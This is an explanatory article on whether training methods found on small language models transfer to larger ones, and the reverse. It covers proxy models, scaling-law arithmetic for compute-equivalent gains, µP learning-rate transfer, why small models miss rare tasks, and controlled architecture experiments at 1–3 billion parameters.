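# Whether methods found on small language models work on larger ones, and the reverse

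## What it means for a method to work at another model size

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. There are usually billions of them. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Almost nobody can try an idea on a model of that size just to see whether it helps, so researchers try it on a small model and hope that the result carries over.

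A method that works at one model size may not work at another. A change that speeds up the training of a small model may do little for a large one, and a technique that needs a capable model may appear useless on a weak one. Small-to-large transfer means that a method found on small models keeps its benefit on larger ones. Large-to-small transfer means that a method found on large models keeps its benefit on smaller ones, which matters because people discover techniques on the strongest models and then want to use them on cheaper ones. A proxy model is a small model that researchers train to predict what would happen if they trained a larger one the same way. The target model is the one on which the method has to work.

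### How developers build and use a language model

The first long stage is pretraining. Software splits a very large collection of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model predicts each next token, and after every batch of predictions an algorithm called an optimizer adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens a little more likely. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it has not trained on, so lower is better. Bengio and colleagues say this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces the base model, which can continue almost any text but is awkward to use as an assistant.

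Post-training makes the base model useful. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and training makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from human preferences or, in reinforcement learning with checked answers, from an automatic test, such as whether a sum is right or code runs correctly. Label-free reinforcement learning uses no known answers and bases the reward on the agreement among the model's attempts or on its confidence. Developers can also make a small model stronger by distillation, which trains it on the outputs of a better one.

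After training, the weights stay fixed, and a user steers the model with a prompt. In-context learning is doing a task from instructions or examples in that prompt. Zero-shot ability is how well a model does a task with no examples in the prompt and no training on that task. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

A "method" can apply at any of these points. It may be a new optimizer, a filter for the pretraining text, a different reward, or a sentence added to a prompt. It may also be just a better value for a hyperparameter, a setting that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights).

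### What counts as size

"Size" usually means the number of parameters, which can be counted in two ways. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only a few of the model's many blocks, so fewer parameters are active for each token than the model has in total. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a mixture of experts from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion parameters in total but only 104 billion active ones, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The total count determines how much memory the model occupies, and the active count determines how much calculation each token takes. Which count matters depends on what is being studied. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested a large set of models on obscure factual questions and found that, among mixtures of experts, the total count predicted scores better than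 the active count, accounting for 67% of the variation against 41%.

Data is the number of tokens a model is trained on. A 2022 rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) notes that the ratio in practice ranges from that level to more than 50 times as much. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore have been trained on very different amounts of data. Compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

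A model's capability, meaning what it can do, can change without its size changing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as its predecessor, Kimi K3, with much more post-training. The score on an internal coding test rose from 55.95% to 61.2% with no new base model. Capability at a given size also rises from year to year. *Small models, big threats* (2026) uses leaderboard data for over 5,000 open models and finds that the size needed to reach one score fell about tenfold in a year, though some developers may have tuned their models to the tests. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) calls the ratio of capability to parameters "capability density" and acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability accurately.

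Li notes that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on reasoning tests. But across 100 models with known release dates, Li found no detectable gain over time in knowledge of obscure facts at a given model size. Such facts can't be inferred from other facts, so they have to take up space in the weights.

A finding from 2022 that some technique "fails below 10 billion parameters" may describe a level of reasoning that far smaller models have since reached. The cause may also have been the models' training data rather than their size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment called OctoThinker, in which one reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models and failed entirely on Llama models. The guide attributes the difference to Qwen's earlier training on text rich in reasoning, which had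 left it with habits of self-correction that the reward could strengthen.

### Why researchers use proxy models

Using a smaller model saves more compute than the difference in size suggests. When data grows in step with parameters, doubling the model doubles both factors in the compute formula, so the run needs four times the compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 runs at 34 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Those models are about 8, 32 and 256 times smaller, and compute falls with the square of the reduction in size. By the same rule, one run at 100 billion parameters uses as much compute as 10,000 runs at 1 billion. A researcher who gives up a single large experiment can compare hundreds of settings on small models and repeat the comparisons with close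 results.

Rich laboratories also experiment heavily. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the training runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. These estimates are highly uncertain. The rest of the spending also covers synthetic data and unreleased models, but a good part of it went on experiments to decide what to put into the final run.

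*αTransfer* (2026) lists some of the uses of proxies in that search. µTransfer (2021) carries learning rates and other hyperparameters from a small model to a large one, and DoReMi (2023) uses a 280-million-parameter model to set the mix of pretraining data for an 8-billion-parameter one. Researchers also train a series of small models and fit a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow. The curve flattens towards an irreducible loss, which no amount of scale removes. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites one such forecast, in which a team accurately predicted the performance of its 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with a thousandth of the compute.

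But a forecast of how well one recipe will do is not yet a forecast of whether a change to the recipe will help.

### The effect of a method, and how it changes with size

The second kind of forecast needs a definition of "help". König and colleagues borrow one from the study of cause and effect. Take a training recipe ψ, which is everything the developers control: architecture, data, optimizer, random seeds. Let *a* be the change under test and *y* the outcome of interest. The effect of the method is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it:

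τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

If a model reaches a loss of 2.95 with a new optimizer and 3.00 with the old one, with everything else equal, the new optimizer's effect is −0.05, an improvement. The effect of adding a sentence to a prompt is likewise the accuracy with the sentence minus the accuracy without it. The recipe ψ includes the model's size, so a method's effect is defined only for a particular size.

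Whether a method's benefit appears to shrink with model size can depend on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a method saves a third of the compute at every size. Because loss falls more slowly as compute grows, the same saving produces a smaller difference in loss at larger sizes. Researchers therefore often convert results into a compute-equivalent gain, which is the old method's compute divided by the compute the new method needs to match its result. In this example, the gain is 1.5 at every size.

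With the unit settled, there are four patterns to look for as models grow. The effect may stay constant, which is what anyone assumes who copies a small-scale result without adjustment. It may shrink. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* reports that some new optimizers trained models below 1 billion parameters 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the standard AdamW, and a 1.2-billion model only 1.1 times as fast. Or it may grow. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) measured how efficiently models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters turn reinforcement learning compute into lower loss, and larger models were consistently more efficient, though the gains levelled off towards the top. (On an equal budget the 32-billion model even led the 72-billion one at first, because it could take more training steps.)

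In the last pattern, the method does nothing or does harm until the model reaches a threshold level of capability. For example, asking a model to review its own answer might help a strong model correct its mistakes but lead a weak one to replace correct answers with wrong ones. Several failures of reinforcement learning on small models may fit this pattern.

Each pattern sets its own trap, and the trap changes with the direction of the test.

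| As models grow, the effect… | Tested on small models, meant for large ones | Tested on large models, meant for small ones |
|---|---|---|
| stays constant | No error | No error |
| shrinks | Adopting a method that stops working | Discarding a method that would have worked |
| grows | Discarding a method that would have worked | Adopting a method that stops working |
| is absent or harmful below some capability | Discarding a method that would have worked | Adopting a method that does nothing or does harm |

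*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives a clear example of adopting the wrong method, in this case as training compute grows. Performance levels off at different ceilings for different reinforcement learning methods, and some methods that look better on a small compute budget do worse when the curves are extended to a large one. A short test favours a method that improves quickly, even if its ceiling is low.

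A team that tests a method only on large models might wrongly discard one that would help small models. For example, the largest models already store many of the facts that a lookup tool would supply, so the team might see little benefit and drop the tool, even though a small model, which can store fewer facts, would have gained a lot from it.

These errors differ in how likely anyone is to notice them. A laboratory that adopts a bad method for a large run wastes money and may find out. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that frontier laboratories may stick to tried recipes partly because the cost of a failed risk grows with the size of the run. A laboratory that discards a good method after a small test usually never finds out its mistake, because nobody runs the large experiment. Published successes of small-to-large transfer therefore leave out most failures of this kind, and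 there is no good way to count them.

### What a small experiment can and cannot establish

König and colleagues use a scheme from the social sciences that groups the ways a study can mislead under four kinds of validity.

A result has statistical validity if it is unlikely to be due to chance. When a researcher trains one small model with a new optimizer and one without, and the new optimizer wins narrowly, the order might have flipped with other random starting weights. A result has internal validity if the method caused the difference. Newer models with a newer architecture may score higher than old ones, but they have also trained on newer data, often closer to the test questions, and the architecture may have contributed nothing to the higher scores. A result has external validity if the effect also holds elsewhere, for example in a 90-billion-parameter model as well as the 1-billion-parameter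 model where it was found. A result has construct validity if the experiment measured what it was meant to measure. To learn how far pretraining exposes private documents, some researchers fine-tune an already pretrained model on such documents several times. Models tend to forget text that they saw once, early in pretraining, so this experiment overstates how much pretraining exposes.

Proxy models do well on most of this list. They are cheap enough to train many times, which deals with luck, and the researcher controls the recipe, which deals with cause. They also leave the method and the outcome as they were. What remains is external validity, and here König and colleagues make their main point about proxies: experiments on proxy models alone cannot establish that a result holds at the target size. Their condition for a sound proxy is an equation,

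τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′)

where ψ is the target recipe and ψ′ its scaled-down version. Proxy runs measure the right-hand side. A thousand more of them would measure it more precisely, and the left-hand side would be as unknown as before.

If a gain holds steady at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, it may well hold at 1 billion, but the same results are compatible with a gain that fades at 500 million. Small models also give no sign of an ability that appears only above some larger size. Calling the trend a scaling law does not remove this uncertainty, since, as König and colleagues remark, the name usually amounts to a claim that the small results extend to larger scales. They also cite work in which conclusions about data selection from small runs no longer held once training settings other than size changed.

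The equation is stricter than most decisions require. A laboratory choosing between two optimizers can accept a gain that shrinks, provided it does not change sign, and König and colleagues allow for effects that vary predictably with scale. In the optimizer comparison above, the methods that treat the weights as matrices stayed ahead of the rest even as the speedup over AdamW shrank. This looser requirement is easier for a proxy to meet, but the difficulty remains because neither the sign nor the magnitude of the effect has been observed at the target size.

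Outside evidence can narrow the gap. A theory may explain why an effect should persist, or a field may have a track record of successful predictions. König and colleagues consider that record good for pretraining loss and less dependable for other outcomes. The direct remedy is to do a larger training run. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits its laws on small and medium budgets, tests each law's predictions at 10 times the compute, and then does one run at 100 times the compute with settings chosen using the laws. This last run can show whether those settings perform as forecast, but it can't show the effect of using them, because there is no run at that scale without them for comparison. Frontier developers usually lack such a comparison because they can afford to train the model only once.

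## What theory predicts about gains at other sizes

When it is too expensive to compare two methods at the target size, researchers have to estimate the gain by reasoning. They usually start with scaling laws, because the difference between the old method's curve and the new method's curve gives a predicted gain at every size.

### The scaling law

The formula in widest use comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper behind the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter:

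L(p, d) = e + z/p^i + n/d^k

L is the pretraining loss of a model with p parameters trained on d tokens. Researchers find e, z, i, n and k by fitting the formula to finished runs. The irreducible loss, e, exists because text is partly unpredictable. After "She was born in", for example, even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty which town comes next. The term z/p^i is the loss due to the model's limited size, and n/d^k is the loss due to limited data. The exponents i and k set how fast these two terms shrink as p and d grow.

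*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the fitted values e = 1.69, z = 406.4, n = 410.7, i = 0.34 and k = 0.28. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.35 and 0.54, for a total loss of 2.58. Ten times the data would cut the last term to 0.28. Unlimited data would remove that term and lower the loss to 2.04, and only more parameters could reduce it further.

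Since compute C is about 6pd, a larger model gets fewer tokens on the same budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split by writing d as C/(6p) and finding where the slope of the loss is zero. At that point i · z/p^i equals k · n/d^k. The two terms therefore keep a fixed proportion as the budget grows and shrink at the same rate, which leaves a simple power of compute:

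L − e = a · C^(−α), where α = ik/(i + k)

With the values above, α is 0.154, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor.

### From two curves to a gain

Suppose the old method follows a · C^(−α) and the new one b · C^(−β), both measured above the same floor e. Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C): the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Setting the two losses equal gives

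b · (C/f)^(−β) = a · C^(−α)

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every size. A small difference in loss then corresponds to a large difference in compute. With both exponents at 0.05, a method that lowers the loss above the floor by 2% has a gain of 0.98^(−20), or about 1.5.

If the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with compute. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.06, the gain is proportional to C^(1 − 5/6) = C^(1/6), so a thousandfold rise in compute multiplies it by 1000^(1/6), or about 3.2. A gain of 1.5 in a proxy run would become 4.7. If the two exponents were swapped, the same rise in compute would divide the gain by about 4.

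The curves may also cross. Suppose the new method needs 1.5 times as much compute as the old one in the proxy run, a gain of 0.67. With the exponents from the example, it would break even at 11 times that run's compute and reach a gain of 2.1 at 1,000 times. Gundlach and colleagues say such methods may exist, and they measured a steeper curve for the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, than for the older LSTM.

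### How far the gain formula can be trusted

The arithmetic is sound, but its inputs are hard to measure. In the worked example, the ratio between the two losses above the floor changes by only 7% over the thousandfold range, and a proxy experiment usually covers a much shorter range. The gain in that example grows 3.2-fold, but it would grow 1.9-fold if β were really 0.055 and 7.2-fold if β were 0.07. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between two measured exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain in one of their long extrapolations changed from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860.

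One remedy is to fit the ratio of the two losses directly. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) do this mainly to compare kinds of text, but note that it also works for comparing methods. The ratio follows a power law, and the sign of the exponent shows whether the gap widens or closes. They advise against interpreting that sign unless it passes a significance test based on resampling the runs.

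A different problem is that the floor, e, is hard to estimate from small runs. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to independent samples of small runs, and the curves agreed near the data but implied very different values of e. At large enough sizes, the predicted difference between two methods depends mostly on those values. Lourie and colleagues compared two designs that differ in where the transformer rescales its internal signals. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the one that was behind in the experiments overtook the other when the curves were extrapolated beyond the tested sizes. When they fitted a shared floor, it never did. Sharing e is the right choice if it is a property of the text, but then that assumption, rather than the data, determines which design is predicted to win.

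A single power law may also be the wrong shape. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted a curve with a bend and got an exponent of about 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale. Extrapolating from the small-scale exponent alone would greatly overestimate the improvement at large scale. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the three-term law on runs left out of the fit, and its predictions got worse as the compute gap between those runs and the fitted ones widened.

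Some changes do not fit the gain formula even if the law for L is exactly right. Before Chinchilla, developers followed a 2020 rule that put most additional compute into parameters and little into data. Gundlach and colleagues derived an expression for the gain from switching to the Chinchilla split. It gives about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ operations, 1.1 at 10¹⁸ and 3.4 at 10²². The old rule happened to be nearly right near 10¹⁸, so an experiment at that scale would have found almost no gain.

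### Keeping the learning rate right as models widen

Both curves also depend on good hyperparameters at every size. Copying them from a small model to a large one often fails. Yang and colleagues showed this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) with a simple image classifier. As its layers widened from 256 units to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten, and the small network's best rate ruined the large one's training.

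Each unit adds up one contribution from every unit in the layer below, so the width of that layer is the number of terms in the sum. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative contributions partly cancel and the total grows only with the square root of the width. Training updates push the weights in directions that match the incoming signal, so the changes add up instead of cancelling, and their total grows with the width itself. Optimizers of the Adam family move each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the network, so in a layer 16 times as wide, the same learning rate changes the output about 16 times as much.

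Lowering the learning rate for the whole network does not fix this, because some layers don't have the problem. The embedding layer, which converts each token into a list of numbers, looks up one row per token, so it has no long sum that could grow. A learning rate low enough for the other layers would leave a wide model's embeddings almost untrained.

Maximal update parametrization, or µP, adjusts each type of layer differently as a model gets wider. With the Adam optimizer, it divides the learning rate of the hidden and output layers by the width and leaves the embeddings' learning rate unchanged. It also starts the output layer with smaller random weights and changes one scaling factor in the attention mechanism. A given overall learning rate then has about the same effect at any width, so researchers can tune a narrow proxy and copy its settings to a wide target, as in the µTransfer procedure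 mentioned earlier.

The best-known demonstration used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Yang and colleagues searched for hyperparameters on a 40-million-parameter proxy, using 7% of the compute needed to pretrain the target. The resulting model beat the original's published results and was comparable to the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. It reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for their own rerun of the original recipe, but either of two other differences may explain part of that gap. The rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention, and the new model ran at higher numerical precision because training had kept breaking down.

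It is not obvious why the best settings for a small proxy also work for a larger model. The proxy's best settings must already be close to those of a very wide model, while its loss must still be much worse, or there would be no point in training the large one. *Tensor Programs V* leaves open why the settings stabilize at a smaller width than the loss. Someone testing a new method on a proxy would like to know which other properties of a model also stabilize at small widths, but no theory identifies them.

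### What µP leaves out, and later repairs

The derivation covers width only. *Tensor Programs V* tested transfer across depth, batch size and training length by experiment, with some exceptions. Settings that control overfitting are not expected to transfer. Later work found that depth matters a good deal. *Arithmetic-Mean μP for Modern Architectures* (2025) cites a proof that in simple networks under µP, the best learning rate scales as depth to the power −3/2, so a network with four times as many layers needs an eighth of the rate. In image models, *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found that a rate tuned on a 12-layer proxy carried over well to wider models but not to a much deeper one. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) derives rules for scaling width and depth together and tests them in short runs of about 300 million tokens.

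The learning rate also needs a separate correction for training length. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) found in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* that the best learning rate falls with the square root of the number of training steps, so a run four times as long needs half the rate. They also compared 4,842 schedules for lowering the rate during training and found that the best schedule for a short run never matched the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one.

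Mlodozeniec and colleagues' combined rules cover all the dimensions in their paper's title. They tuned a 50-million-parameter model with separate hyperparameters for each type of component, and a model with a single shared set needed 2.3 times as much training to match it. When they carried both sets of hyperparameters over to about 600 times the compute, the advantage fell to 1.32 times. The separate settings transferred in the sense that they still did better than the shared set, but most of the gain was lost. Mlodozeniec and colleagues do not know whether better transfer rules would have preserved the gain or whether large models benefit less from such tuning.

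Developers still adopted µP widely. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, list several open models that use variants of it and note that Meta's Llama 4 used an internal technique called MetaP. But their measurements showed that the theory's argument about updates matching the incoming signal held only briefly at the start of training. After that, the effect of an update no longer depended on width as µP assumes, and µP's smaller learning rates for wide models would have been a mistake.

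Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, made up for the mistake as long as its strength did not fall with the learning rate. In the standard form of weight decay, the strength does fall, and learning rates transferred poorly to a 1-billion-parameter model. So µP often works in practice partly for reasons outside its theory, which makes it harder to predict where it will stop working.

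Even a perfect version of the theory would not predict the gain from a new optimizer or architecture. But it would prevent one common kind of false result, in which a good method fails on a large model only because its learning rate was wrong.

### Why small models fail to learn rare tasks

A scaling law predicts a model's total loss, but not what a larger model learns that a smaller one doesn't. With the fitted values used earlier, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens reaches a loss of 1.94, while no amount of data brings the 1-billion-parameter model below 2.04. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) use this gap only as motivation, because a fitted curve may not hold for unlimited data. They then investigate which part of the data the small model fails to learn.

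They start with a simplified mathematical model in which a network of a given width has room for a fixed number of features, and each task needs several. A feature's value is how often its task occurs multiplied by how much the feature reduces the error on that task. The best network of a given width keeps only the most valuable features.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and in both tasks successive features are worth 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by frequency, the common task's first four features are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature is worth 0.05. A network with room for four features learns only the common task's, although it could easily have learned the rare task if trained on it alone. A network with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature.

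Training adds a second difficulty, because rare examples arrive far apart. Each one moves the network a little towards the rare task, but in a small network, updates from common tasks overwrite that progress before the next rare example arrives. A large network has learned the common tasks well enough that they produce only weak updates, so the progress accumulates. Huang and colleagues confirmed this by withholding a rare task for long stretches and then presenting it in larger batches, while keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned the task briefly after each batch and then lost it, while wide ones kept improving at it.

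They then pretrained language models of the open OLMo family, with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two artificial tasks that the text would not otherwise contain, both using 100 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. The comparison task required the model to learn a hidden ordering of these tokens from example pairs. The other task was modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. They varied how often examples appeared, from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches, and kept half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task for testing.

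Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. They also did better on the unseen examples, so they had not just memorised the answers. On modular addition, only the larger models at higher frequencies learned the general rule. Loss on the task was higher with 100 examples every 100 batches than with one example in every batch.

Huang and colleagues also looked for the overwriting itself, in the neurons that matter most for the comparison task. They measured how much the updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction needed for the task, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (full overlap). The overlap averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, where it varied widely between batches, and practically zero in the 1-billion-parameter model. This fits the theory, but the evidence comes from one task and one small group of neurons.

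The account suggests that model size and the frequency of a task in the training data can partly replace each other. Huang and colleagues note that showing a model more examples of a task may take fewer resources than enlarging the model. A new data mixture could therefore help a small model with a skill that a large one would have learned anyway, and the benefit would shrink as model size grows. The theory cannot predict how large the benefit would be for a real skill, such as debugging code, because nobody knows how to measure how often such a skill appears in web text or how many features it needs. Huang and colleagues tested no model above 4 billion parameters. They also think that limits on what a small model can represent, and on how efficiently it uses data, are part of the explanation.

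### Behaviour after pretraining

All of these theories are about pretraining, and predicting useful behaviour from pretraining loss requires more assumptions. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier findings that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, but only if they were pretrained on the same data. They also cite a survey in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale.

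Held and colleagues got better results with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Accuracy followed loss along an S-shaped curve, which also fitted models from other developers, so the same improvement in loss can add many points in the middle of the curve and almost none at either end. The result also depended on how they worded the test. With the usual format, compute explained only 28% of the variation in loss on the exam questions, compared with 61% for a format they designed for the purpose.

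Post-training is even further from what the theories cover. The three-term law has no term for a reward, a prompt or a set of fine-tuning examples. Researchers can fit new laws to reinforcement learning runs, but they have to measure the constants again because the pretraining law doesn't supply them. *Tensor Programs V* warns that µTransfer may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets, where overfitting is the main problem.

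The account of rare tasks does not settle the matter either. Huang and colleagues cite work in which post-training taught small models tasks they had not learned in pretraining, which makes sense if common tasks had interfered with learning them and the models had not simply lacked capacity. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples might then close a gap that seemed to be due to model size. Reinforcement learning might not, because it can only reward what the model already does at least occasionally, and a small model that has overwritten a rare skill may never produce a correct attempt.

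## Controlled pretraining experiments on architectures and optimizers

Researchers cannot work out from theory how much a change will help, so they have to train models with and without it at several sizes and measure the difference. Architectures and optimizers suit this test because the two models at each size can train on exactly the same text.

### Early doubts about architecture results

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) studied why most proposed changes to the transformer had not been widely adopted. They rebuilt more than 40 of them in one codebase, on a model of about 220 million parameters, and most brought no improvement. They suspected that the published gains had depended on details of the original code and tasks. This explanation does not involve model size, so a method can fail to transfer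 even to a model of the same size.

Narang and colleagues retuned one architecture to test whether the modifications only needed better hyperparameters. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 of the 25 attempts still fell short.

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found that the best one changed with scale.

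A ranking of architectures can change between model sizes because the architectures scale differently. It can also change because the researchers found good hyperparameters at one size and poor ones at another, in which case the change is not evidence of how the architectures scale.

### How much tuning a small model needs

Lourie and colleagues argue that poor tuning explains much of the bad reputation of small experiments. They trained Llama-style transformers with 4 million to 268 million parameters on educational web text. Their main experiment used about 3,800 random configurations of seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They fitted the three-term scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked its predictions on models with up to 268 million.

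Then they repeated the fit as if they had tried fewer configurations at each size. With 4 per size, no law was visible. With 16, they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. A scaling law describes the best loss that a model of each size can reach. With only four configurations, the best one may be close to the optimum at one size and far from it at the next, so the points no longer form a curve.

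Other choices that scaling researchers argue about mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable scaling laws. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the prediction error by 98%, but the law was still recognizable without it.

Small models need this much searching because few configurations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of including at least one such configuration at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger one. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73%. This standard is also loose, since 0.1 bits per character is roughly 0.3 in the usual loss per token, which is several times the difference between most competing methods.

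The number of hyperparameters that matter near the optimum also fell to about one. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers should search thoroughly at small sizes, where a 4-million-parameter run takes under an hour on one chip, and can then use the result on larger models with little adjustment. They add that the pattern might differ under maximal update parametrization.

If they are right, many published comparisons between small models mostly reflect which method happened to have better hyperparameters. But their evidence ends at 268 million parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses nearly 400 times as many for each token, and tuning that gets easier between 4 and 134 million parameters may not keep getting easier up to that size. Size can also affect more than sensitivity to hyperparameters. For example, a large model's training run can break down in ways that a small model's never does.

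### A test case with a known answer

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on the question of where to put a transformer's normalization layers, which had taken the field almost three years to settle. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running signal, and normalization layers rescale the numbers to keep them in a workable range. The original 2017 design rescales the signal after each addition (post-norm). A later design rescales only the copy that goes into the block (pre-norm). In 2019 an influential study found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for translation with plenty of data. A theoretical analysis in 2020 settled the question in favour of pre-norm, whose advantage is greatest in deep models.

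Lourie and colleagues trained pre-norm and post-norm models at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They trained 128 pre-norm configurations at each size. For post-norm, they trained 511 configurations at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million. By their conversion rates, this took about as much compute as five runs at 1 billion parameters. They then ran four checks.

They first checked whether the search had come close to the best settings. Near an optimum, loss rises roughly as a quadratic function of the hyperparameters, plus some noise, so the best results of a random search should follow a known distribution. The pre-norm results fit this distribution readily, but the post-norm results fit it only among the very best runs, which suggests that good settings were rarer for post-norm.

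Next they checked whether larger models were easier to tune. As pre-norm models grew, their runs formed a clear cluster near the best loss. Post-norm models improved only slightly, and many of their runs still clustered at a worse loss.

They also checked that loss was a fair basis for comparing the two designs. Models with equal loss scored about the same on several simple benchmarks, whichever design they used.

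Finally, they fitted scaling laws for pre-norm and post-norm to the two smaller sizes and compared them with the results at 134 million parameters. The match was excellent for pre-norm and reasonable for post-norm, though more tuning might have improved the post-norm match.

Pre-norm scaled better over the whole tested range, but in the extrapolation described earlier, post-norm eventually wins if each design has its own irreducible loss. Lourie and colleagues discount that extrapolation as unreliable and recommend pre-norm, which does better at scales close to those tested and is easier to tune. Their advice is sensible and agrees with what developers learned from larger models, but they knew that answer in advance. With a new architecture, nobody would know whether a predicted crossover was noise or real, and a team following the same advice would have to ignore it either way.

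### Architecture changes at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues at Tencent repeated Narang and colleagues' experiment with newer modifications and larger models. They trained a baseline and 19 modified versions at 1.2 billion parameters, each on 23 billion tokens with the same hyperparameters, and scored them on 12 benchmarks. Across three runs with different random seeds, the baseline's average score had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

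Six modifications beat the baseline by more than twice that, and six did worse by as much. But with 19 comparisons, there is about a 62% chance that at least one useless change passes the usual significance test. After correcting for this, two improvements remained significant: Softpick, which changes how attention weights are computed, and HybridNorm, which uses pre-norm in one half of each block and post-norm in the other.

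The team then tried 12 of the modifications at 3 billion parameters. Nine runs finished, in which seven modifications still helped and two still hurt. The order among the seven changed a good deal. A combination that had ranked seventh at the smaller size came first, and Softpick fell from first to sixth. Some of this reshuffling must be chance, because each method had only one run. The 3-billion baseline was also a single run, so if it happened to score low, all seven modifications would look better than they are. Luck alone probably can't explain the gains, though, since even the smallest was more than four times the noise measured at 1.2 billion.

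The other three runs broke down, including HybridNorm's. Zhao and colleagues trained it again with two more seeds, and each run failed between steps 2,800 and 3,500. They blame its post-norm half, because post-norm lets the signals inside the model grow more variable with depth, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. So one of only two clear improvements at 1.2 billion parameters was unusable at 3 billion with the same settings. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a gentler learning rate might have prevented the failures.

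Their results also cast doubt on using loss to compare architectures. A version that replaced the usual attention formula with a sigmoid function had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its benchmark average was 16 points lower. Lourie and colleagues found no such gap between pre-norm and post-norm. Equal loss may mean equal capability for some architectural changes and not for others. A team can check this with little extra compute by running a few benchmarks alongside the loss.

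Attention residuals, a design from Moonshot's Kimi team, are another example of how hard it is to reject a method at this scale. They lowered the average by 6.1 points at 1.2 billion parameters and 6.7 at 3 billion, but the Kimi team reported benefits in a large mixture-of-experts model. The method may need a big model or different settings, or Zhao and colleagues' version may differ from the original in some way that matters.

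### Muon's start in speed-record runs

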